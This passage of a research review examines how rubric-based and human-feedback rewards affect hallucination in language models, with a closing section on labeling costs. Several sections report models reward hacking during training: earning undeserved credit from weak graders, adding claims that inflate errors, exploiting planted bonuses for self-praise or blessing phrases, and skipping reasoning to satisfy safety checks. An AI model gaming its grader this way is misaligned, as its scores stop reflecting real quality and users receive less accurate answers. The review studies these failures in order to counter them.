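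Language models did all the scoring, and the graders received the same instructions in training and in the four main tests. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model learning what such a grader accepts.

### Credit that a better grader would refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied that possibility by varying the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with machine-written rubrics, using the cheap, error-prone GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts had no effect on training.

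To separate real improvement from reward hacking, the researchers looked at criteria the model had just learned to satisfy. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it 25 training steps earlier. The measure is

$$\text{share of new credit that is wrong} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if it is newly credited, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Requiring all three to reject it makes this a cautious estimate.

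| Grader used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An ordinary audit would have missed most of this problem, because only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the original model's medical answers wrongly accepted a criterion. Wrong verdicts made up a much larger share of the new credit, as the earlier calculation of reward hacking would predict. The problem also occurred in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

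The difference also appeared on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which were not used in training. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave an answer credit for a criterion. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the grader read something into the answer that wasn't there. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. This last kind matters most for hallucination, because a grader that matches topics may give a false statement the same credit as a true one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes accounted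 for nearly the same share of each model's errors.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when an answer scores high on a criterion without containing the information the criterion requires. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed during training that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. These false claims are hallucinations, and the reward may have encouraged them. The researchers regraded such answers, instructing the grader to give no credit for these claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

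### When the rubric leaves out the errors

A good grader can still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. To test for this second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

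| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, an answer with one or two incorrect claims scores 5 and an answer with three or four scores 3, so a drop of 0.85 is roughly one more incorrect claim per answer.

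However, judges working without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it made them more likely to prefer the original model. Judges with no instructions about length or errors might have been more evenly divided.

To find out what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with 1.1% unclassified. The largest group, with 49.4% of the weight, rewarded specific statements, such as an explanation of why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy. Items that required the grader to check whether the answer was true carried only 3.6%.

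During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighted by importance, presence criteria account for essentially all of the 13.5-point rise in the rubric score. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those with higher presence scores tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). In both this experiment and the one that trained Qwen3-4B with the rubric-only reward, the model seems to have added claims without becoming much less reliable per claim. A user who acts on every statement in a medical answer is still worse off, because the answer contains more errors.

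Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Training on rubrics dominated by presence criteria coincided with longer answers and more errors, but the results don't establish that the imbalance caused the errors. Testing that would require changing the criteria's weights and training again, which they suggest as a next step. They also trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results.

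The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. The questions themselves may explain the difference. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria, but that can't be the reason, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the ratings were made without any rubric.

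### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many faults at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one known fault at a time. One grader scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with each bonus on two sets of tasks.

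The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered its score to 36.1. The bonuses for particular words and for blessings led to smaller gains, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2.

When the model began exploiting a bonus depended on how often the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. On HealthBench, it began exploiting the blessing bonus around step 68 and the self-praise bonus around step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Ordinary improvement therefore tended to remove self-praise before the model could learn that it increased the reward.

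This study reproduces reward hacking in general and doesn't repeat Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment or measure hallucination. But its timing result suggests that a model might learn early to exploit a grader's tendency to reward invented details, because good answers also tend to contain specific details.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader reduced both failures that Mahmoud and colleagues identified. It gave credit wrongly far less often, and the decline in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the judges without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers overall only 37.6% of the time.

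Stopping training earlier also helps, if the developer knows when to stop. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the training grader's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked, so they can't be used to choose the stopping point. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a measure that requires no other grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

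In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step. A fixed trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earned credit only some of the time. All answers to the same prompt were still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them remained fair.

On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half of the criteria hidden, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Late in training, the share of criteria that the training grader credited but the stronger judge rejected was 29.5% with hidden criteria and 37.3% without. Hiding criteria slowed the decline, but stopping either run near its peak would have preserved far more of the score. The experiment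 measured rubric scores, which could improve without any reduction in false claims.

### Penalizing false claims

Data from Mahmoud and colleagues weakly support adding absence criteria, the obvious remedy for a rubric dominated by presence criteria. Answers that met more of the absence criteria had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims, with a correlation of −0.12. This correlation doesn't show that giving these criteria more weight would reduce errors.

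The wording of an absence criterion limits what a model can learn from it. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements. As with G, the first error is penalized and later ones have no effect. The original model met only 36% of the criteria that checked correctness, so for many of its answers, further errors would not have lowered the score on those criteria. A separate penalty for each false claim would avoid this problem.

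Narrower criteria depend on someone foreseeing the error and on the information the grader receives. In *V-Rubrics*, the grader receives the answer and the criterion but not the image the answer describes, so it can catch an invented object only if the criterion gives it enough information.

Adding a general support check to the rubric score doesn't require such foresight, and it has the best experimental evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, replacing half of the rubric reward with the support score G raised the share of fully supported answers from 9.7% to 25.8% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 49.9% for the DeepSeek model. Coverage fell by about 7 points in both cases but stayed above the original models' level. The researchers argue for adding the two scores instead of letting a failed support check cancel the rubric credit, but none of the five rewards in their main comparison uses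 such a veto, so the results don't show how a veto would compare.

### Rubrics revised during training

Another approach is to update the rubric as the model finds new ways to satisfy it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, did this for a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. They started from Qwen3-8B and first taught it to imitate research sessions generated by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

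1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes an initial rubric from what it finds.
2. At each training step, the model being trained writes several reports on the question.
3. The rubric writer compares these reports and adds positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.
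4. Software discards added criteria that give every report the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of this gain doesn't depend on revising the rubrics, since the average was up to 2 points lower without revision, although the gap grew as training continued. This comparison covers the whole revision process, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative criteria.

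Evidence also improved the initial rubrics. In a shorter run, training with rubrics based on web searches raised the average score from 54.7 to 56.7, while rubrics written from memory raised it to 55.6. On HealthBench, the rubrics written from memory lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8, while the search-based ones left it almost unchanged at 37.9. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the audits of graders, in which access to evidence mattered a great deal.

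These scores measure the general quality of reports. A more direct check for hallucination used 47 questions about genetic diseases and measured how many cited claims their sources fully supported. DR Tulu did substantially better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools. The improvement includes the effect of the imitation stage, so it can't be attributed to rubrics alone.

Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops and cause the criteria to drift. Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most could also concentrate training on those the model is learning to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a related method that keeps the rubric fixed but gives more weight to the criteria whose scores vary most. Late in training, a model trained this way scored 27.0% on difficult medical questions, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. DR Tulu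 may avoid this problem because it keeps adding new criteria.

### Checks that don't need a grader

Some criteria are simple enough for ordinary software to check. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used such criteria to train AI agents that call tools such as web search. Its rubrics cover the choice of tools (such as whether the agent called a particular search tool), the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. A language model judges whether the agent refused, and software checks every other kind of criterion.

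The researchers trained on 2,353 tasks, most of them harmful requests. They then measured hallucination with ToolBeHonest, a test of 700 tool-use problems on which higher scores are better.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 42.1 | 8.3 |
| Imitating safe examples | 17.4 | 23.2 | 10.5 |
| Simple rules about refusals and tool use | 53.5 | 56.7 | training failed |
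| One safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model | 56.3 | 57.3 | training failed |
| RUBAS rubrics | 61.6 | 58.6 | 18.5 |

The rubrics gave the best score for all three models. But on Qwen3-8B, the single safe-or-unsafe verdict produced almost 23 of the 28 points of improvement, and on Qwen3-14B, the rubrics scored only about one point higher than the verdict. Most of the reduction in hallucination therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning on cautious tool use, which doesn't require a detailed rubric. The rubrics helped most clearly on GLM-4.7-Flash, where both simpler rewards left the model unable to use tools properly.

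In one example, a tool returned incorrect geographical information. Agents trained by other methods repeated it, while the RUBAS agent corrected it. RUBAS training modestly lowered Qwen3-8B's score on an ordinary tool-calling test, from 83.7 to 79.5.

Software checks were also vulnerable to reward hacking. Loye and colleagues had to penalize responses with no reasoning, because a model could otherwise skip its reasoning to meet the safety criteria more easily. Such checks suit tool calls better than prose, because a simple program can verify that an agent ran a search but not that the biography it then wrote is accurate.

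## Experiments that compare or combine the two signals

The experiments described so far used different models, questions and tests, so comparing their results can't show whether human feedback or pre-defined criteria reduce hallucination more. A few studies allow a more direct comparison by training the same model on different rewards. But in most of them another model replaces the human raters, and all of them measured general quality instead of hallucination.

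### Rubrics and overall scores

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with direct scoring, in which a grader rates an answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria. Neither reward used human ratings of the model's answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench when trained with the best rubric reward than with direct scoring.

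The models that wrote these rubrics had seen a reference answer to each question, but the direct grader hadn't. A smaller experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

| Reward | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score from 1 to 10, guided by a machine-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

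In the first row, the grader saw the reference answer, while in the second only the rubric's writer did. A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and using both helped most. According to the paper, even its weakest rubric reward was significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, so a model can apparently write rubrics about as well as people when given a good answer. This method still requires human expertise, because clinicians had vetted HealthBench's reference answers.

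Removing the "pitfall" items from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The instructions for writing medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so these items mostly covered omissions and bad advice. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether criteria that penalize false statements are useful.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every question, one of which was that the answer contain no factual errors or hallucinations. This fixed list did worse than rubrics written for each question, but the test scores don't show whether it reduced hallucination. GPT-4o-mini graded the final tests as well as the answers during training. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that models trained with this grader receive a lot of undeserved credit, so some of the improvement may not be real.

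### Checklists and preference models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared criteria with two ready-made preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM. This is closer to a comparison with human feedback, but they collected no new human judgments.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a large set of real user requests. A scorer chose the better answer, and the researchers trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They repeated this with different scorers. In the checklist version, for each request, a larger Qwen model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and scored both answers on each item. Small programs helped score items that software can check, such as whether a required word appears.

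| Scorer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork preference model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM preference model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Grader without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Grader with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its answers with another model's on general requests. Only the checklist improved the model on every test, including a fifth one not shown here. But Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led after a correction for length. The paper's title is therefore accurate for detailed instructions but too strong for general requests.

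Overall, both preference models predicted the preferred answers in a separate benchmark more accurately than the checklists did. They were still less reliable as training signals, so a preference model's accuracy on such a benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will work for training another model.

None of the five tests measures hallucination, and the checklists weren't designed to reduce it. For a question about how dyspraxia affects the command of a fire crew, the checklist checks whether the text explains the effects, covers several of them, flows logically, stays relevant and is concise, so an invented explanation could satisfy every item.

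### Do rubrics delay reward hacking?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors about the best answers do the most damage. They rank the starting model's answers by the imperfect reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If u is an answer's rank and q(u) its true quality, the average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

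where β is the strength of the drift penalty, as in RLHF. The formula assumes that training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, and that true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1. When β is 0.1, the top-ranked answer has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the median answer. A rubric may easily distinguish a thorough answer from a poor one, but if it can't distinguish a thorough answer from an equally thorough one with an invented date, it fails where accuracy matters most.

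To make rubrics more accurate for good answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and turn their differences into new criteria. In one medical example, both answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. Only one recommended an urgent scan, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for that.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined using one pair of answers, the model's win rate on medical questions fell rapidly after about 60 training steps. With rubrics refined using several pairs from a range of strong models, the decline began only after about 160 steps. The experiment only compares better rubrics with worse ones, so it doesn't show that rubrics resist reward hacking better than human feedback does, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of this.

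An appendix does include preference models, which learned from GPT-4.1's choices instead of people's. These are the results for medical questions:

| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, pairs from the starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preference model, with added pairs from a stronger model | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
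| Rubrics refined with four strong, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The preference models had higher win rates than the initial rubrics, but the most refined rubrics did best on both measures. The quality of a rubric therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between a rubric and a preference model. GPT-4.1 also made the judgments behind the win rates, so they partly measure how well each reward captured GPT-4.1's preferences.

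The refinement method may do little to reduce false claims. Only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics introduced penalties or prohibitions, and pairs of weaker answers produced more of these than pairs of stronger ones. This makes sense because two excellent answers are more likely to differ in what they include than in obvious mistakes.

### Learning to write rubrics from human comparisons

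Human comparisons can also train a model that writes rubrics. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports on 5,651 queries. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

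The rubric writer was a language model that saw only the query. Its reward was the sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The preference term is +1 if the rubric gives the preferred report a higher score than the other, and −1 if it doesn't. The quality term is another model's rating of the rubric, from 0 to 4. The format term is −1 if software can't read the rubric and 0 otherwise. Lv and colleagues tested how often the rubrics gave the higher score to the report that people preferred.

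| Training of the rubric writer | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Imitating GPT-5's rubrics | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Quality ratings from a model | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Human comparisons | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Both | 65.2% | 65.7% |

Human comparisons improved the rubrics more than a model's ratings did. Adding those ratings to the comparisons changed the result by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance with about 565 test pairs. A general rubric that people wrote and applied to every query was right 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

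Lv and colleagues describe 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit for these figures. But the rubrics were tested against the majority choice of three experts, not one expert's choice. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs and two of three on the rest, so an expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time. That rate is somewhat inflated because the majority includes the expert's own vote, but the rubrics probably have more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

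The rubrics also worked as a training signal. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an existing research model, scored 41.8 on a benchmark of research reports before training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 after training with rubrics from the writer trained on both signals. The researchers didn't train it with rubrics from the preference-only or quality-only writers. They also didn't train an ordinary preference model on the same comparisons, so even this study can't show whether turning human judgments into rubrics works better than standard RLHF.

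The benchmark measures comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, but not factual correctness. Reviewers and an automatic checker had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the comparisons more informative about subtle differences in quality, but left the rubric writer with fewer examples from which to learn that people reject false claims.

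### From a comparison to a reward

A preference for confident wording could pass through this process. For example, suppose two reports on Marie Curie differ only in one sentence about the year of her wedding. The cautious report states that the year could not be established, while the confident one gives the wrong year, 1893.

1. Three experts compare the reports. Their guidelines list concrete facts and numbers as signs of a useful report, and "hedging without substance" as a fault. Two of them miss the error and choose the confident report, so the preference for confident wording enters the data.
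2. The rubric writer proposes several rubrics. One gives a weight of 5 to covering Curie's life and prizes and a weight of 3 to "states dates definitely". Another has the same first item, but gives a weight of 3 to "admits when a date is uncertain".
3. A grader scores both reports on every item. Under the first rubric, the confident report gets (5 + 3)/8 = 1.00 and the cautious one gets 5/8 = 0.63. The second rubric reverses these scores.
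4. The first rubric agrees with the experts and gets a preference reward of +1, while the second gets −1. If both have a quality rating of 3, their total rewards are 4 and 2. Training makes the rubric writer more likely to ask for definite dates, which turns the raters' bias into a written criterion.
5. The rubric writer produces rubrics for new queries, and another model learns to write reports that satisfy them. When that model is unsure of a date in another scientist's life, inventing one raises its score by 3/8, or 0.38.

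An inspector could catch the problem after step 4 by reading the rubrics. Changing the criterion to "gives dates that a cited source supports" would remove the reward for inventing a date, if the grader can check the source. Both reports would then score 0.63, and a report with the correct year and a source would score 1.00. In an ordinary preference model, the same bias would be spread across the model's parameters, so the inspector couldn't remove it by editing a criterion.

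An inspector could also correct the labels after step 1, before training the rubric writer. The experts in the study wrote a short reason for each choice, which the researchers used for quality control. The inspector could search these reasons for praise of confident or definite wording, then check the facts in the corresponding reports. These corrections would have a more lasting effect than editing individual rubrics, because a biased rubric writer would keep producing the same criterion for new queries.

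Inspecting the criteria has limits, however. The trained writer produced 75,251 of them for the study's queries, too many to read carefully. A criterion that looks reasonable, such as "professional and objective tone", could also favor confident answers if the grader takes confidence as a sign of professionalism. The study didn't test its rubrics for this bias.

Penalties for errors may also be too small to counteract it. In the study's sample rubric, which is about network failures, incorrect technical explanations have a weight of −2, while the weights of the positive criteria add up to 34. Under the study's formula, fully violating this criterion lowers the score by 2/29, or 0.07, while fully meeting one of the most important positive criteria raises it by 5/29, or 0.17.

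### Expert writing as the standard

Researchers at Meta tried using experts' published writing instead of raters' choices. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as improving a model's writing through reinforcement learning with rubrics aligned with human experts. *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026), a news article about an earlier Meta blog post, reports the method and results in more detail.

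In one experiment, researchers removed a section from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Language models that compared the two versions preferred the replacement 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. Adding criteria strengthened this preference. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for the task, the replacement scored higher every time, because the rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalize experts for deliberate omissions.

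Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the model's. On papers held out for validation, the expert's average lead over the model went from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds of revision. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, they preferred the trained model's sections 16 times and the untrained model's twice.

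This method assumes that the expert's version is better, which is usually sensible but may not be true of every section. It could also produce rubrics that detect the style of published papers but not their accuracy. The model improved much less on Wikipedia articles, where its score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale that set human writing at 10. Novaknown reports no count of false claims for any of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the trained model hallucinated less.

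Experts can also check an automatic reward instead of providing the reward themselves. *RAR^2* (2026) drops a rubric when it estimates that the differences in rubric scores between a model's current answers are probably no larger than the noise in the grader's verdicts. The resulting training signal agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. But the method targets random error. If a grader consistently scored confident answers as accurate, its verdicts would be stable, and the method would probably keep the rubric.

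### The missing experiment

The table shows how far each study is from a direct comparison of the two signals.

| Study | What the rubrics were compared or combined with | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | A grader's overall score | Quality of medical and scientific answers |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Ready-made preference models and a grader's overall score | Instruction following and general chat |
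| Zhang and colleagues | Preference models trained on GPT-4.1's choices | Quality of general and medical answers |
| Lv and colleagues | New human comparisons, used to train the rubric writer | Quality of research reports |
| Meta's expert-aligned rubrics | Published writing by experts | Quality of papers, stories and Wikipedia articles |

No published experiment appears to have compared hallucination in two copies of the same model, one trained on new human judgments and the other on pre-defined criteria, with the same prompts and budget. Such an experiment would need at least four versions of the model to vary the standard separately from who applies it.

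| Reward | Who or what judges the answers used to build the reward |
|---|---|
| Preference model | People choose the better answer by their own standards |
| Reward model trained on rubric verdicts | People apply written rubrics |
| Rubric grader | A language model applies the same rubrics |
| Claim checker | A language model tests every claim against evidence |

If the model trained on people's rubric verdicts hallucinated less than the one trained on their free choices, the written standard would probably be the reason. If it also hallucinated less than the model trained with the rubric grader, that would suggest people apply the rubrics better than the grader does. Comparing against the claim checker would show whether question-specific rubrics are needed.

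Some questions should come with a document, some should require the model to answer from memory, and some should have no known answer. Raters and graders should have the same documents and search tools, since access to evidence could otherwise explain any difference. All four versions should use the same training algorithm and the same limit on drift from the starting model.

The same budget would buy different amounts of data for the two signals. At 12.5 minutes per comparison, the midpoint of the range Lv and colleagues recommended to their experts, 500 paid hours would cover 2,400 judgments, or 800 pairs with three experts each. If writing a rubric took half an hour, the same 500 hours would produce 1,000 rubrics. The budget should also include the cost of running the graders. Repeating the experiment with a larger budget would show whether one signal benefits more from additional data.

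People who had no part in the training should check the final answers against sources, without a tight time limit and without knowing which version of the model produced them. They should count false claims and unsupported claims separately, record coverage and abstention, and check answers from several points in training.

An experiment would need about 1,500 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% in the share of answers with a false claim. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking the answers would cost about $6,000 per version. Each version would also need several training runs, since checking more answers from a single run can't show whether that run was unusually good or bad.

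## Cost records and evidence from deployed models

Without a direct comparison of the two signals, developers choose partly on price. Each signal has a fixed cost F, which pays for things like guidelines, rubrics or a set of human comparisons, and a cost c for every answer it scores. Scoring N answers costs

$$F + cN$$

When people score every answer, the fixed cost F is small and the cost per answer c is large. A preference model has a large F, but its c is close to zero. Rubrics fall between the two, because somebody has to write them and a grader has to apply them to each answer.

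### Pay for raters and experts

Hourly pay varies widely. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the low end, though those workers were labeling toxic text, not checking facts. The crowd workers who marked errors for Wu and colleagues earned about $16.50 an hour. In 2026 OpenAI was paying 3,000 to 4,000 specialists at least $50 an hour to write realistic work tasks, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Each submission went through three reviews, which added to its cost.

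The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour to answer advanced questions, such as how to test genetic variants linked to heart disease. Each question took about two hours, so one expert answer cost about $200, not counting any fees or reviews. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models.

Time limits affect the cost of each task as much as hourly pay does. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian interview with a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. At $18 an hour, ten minutes of work costs $3.

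Rough estimates of the price of one comparison differ by more than a factor of ten. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, gives $0.30 to $0.67, while *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of notes on Lambert's book, gives $1 to $10. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as small. Buyers tend to discard more of the early batches because the raters and instructions are still being adjusted.

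### A worked example

Suppose a developer needs scores for 1,000,000 training answers. The prices here are hypothetical:

- **Scoring by hand** at $3 an answer costs $3,000,000.
- **A preference model** trained on 50,000 comparisons at $3 each costs $150,000, ignoring the computing needed to run it.
- **Expert rubrics** for 4,000 questions at $20 each cost $80,000, and 1,000,000 gradings at $0.01 add $10,000, for a total of $90,000.

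Scoring answers by hand is impractical at this scale. To match the cost of the rubrics, each answer would have to be scored for 9 cents, which pays for about 20 seconds of work at $16.50 an hour.

The ranking of the other two could easily change. Rubrics lose their advantage if writing one costs more than $35, if each grading costs more than 7 cents, or if each comparison costs less than $1.80. All three are plausible. At $100 an hour, $20 pays for only 12 minutes of an expert's time.

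The example also assumes that the model answers each question 250 times. With GRPO groups of 16 answers, each question would come up about 16 times during training. If each question came up only twice, a million answers would require 31,250 questions, and their rubrics would cost $625,000.

The price of grading depends on which model does it. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $10 per million written, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. If a grader reads 1,500 tokens and writes a 300-token verdict, Sol costs 0.6 cents and Astra 2.4 cents. If the grader reasons first and writes 2,000 tokens in total, Sol costs 2.3 cents and Astra 9.2 cents.

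| Change to the example | Preference model | Expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| A rubric takes two hours at $100 an hour | $150,000 | $810,000 |
| Each question supplies 32 answers, not 250 | $150,000 | $635,000 |
| Astra grades, with reasoning | $150,000 | $172,000 |
| Crowd workers compare pairs for $0.28 | $14,000 | $90,000 |
| Three specialists at $50 an hour compare each pair | $1,563,000 | $90,000 |

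The $0.28 figure is Wu and colleagues' $1.65 payment divided by six, assuming that workers compared all six pairs of four answers. The last row uses 12.5 minutes per judgment, as in the budget for the missing experiment.

The price of the experts' time and the number of questions therefore matter more than the choice of signal. They also help explain why so many projects use machine-written rubrics. If Astra read 1,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each rubric, all 31,250 rubrics would cost about $1,500. But machine-written rubrics can reward unsupported answers, as Qin and colleagues found. Claim checking needs no rubrics, but at SAFE's cost of $0.19 per answer, checking a million answers would cost $190,000.

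A reader who charges less per answer can cost more per error found. Suppose 40 of every 100 answers contain a false claim. A reader who charges $3 per answer and notices 20% of the errors, about the rate among Cecil and Freedman's first readers, finds eight for $300, or $37.50 per error. A reader who charges $9 per answer and notices 80% finds 32 for $900, or about $28 per error. A grader that costs 2 cents per answer and finds half of the errors costs 10 cents per error. But running the grader again may find only the same errors, so a developer who wants to find the rest may have to pay for another method.

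Reserving human labeling for the cases where it adds most can save money. *RLTHF* (2025) proposes a hybrid that targets human feedback, partly because the samples that are hard for a model acting as judge are often the most important for specialized training. If a model labeled 45,000 of 50,000 comparisons at 1 cent each and experts labeled the other 5,000 at $10 each, the total would be about $50,000. Choosing those 5,000 is difficult for hallucination because a judge may be confidently wrong about a plausible invented date, and a scheme that relies on the judge's uncertainty would then never send that answer to a person.

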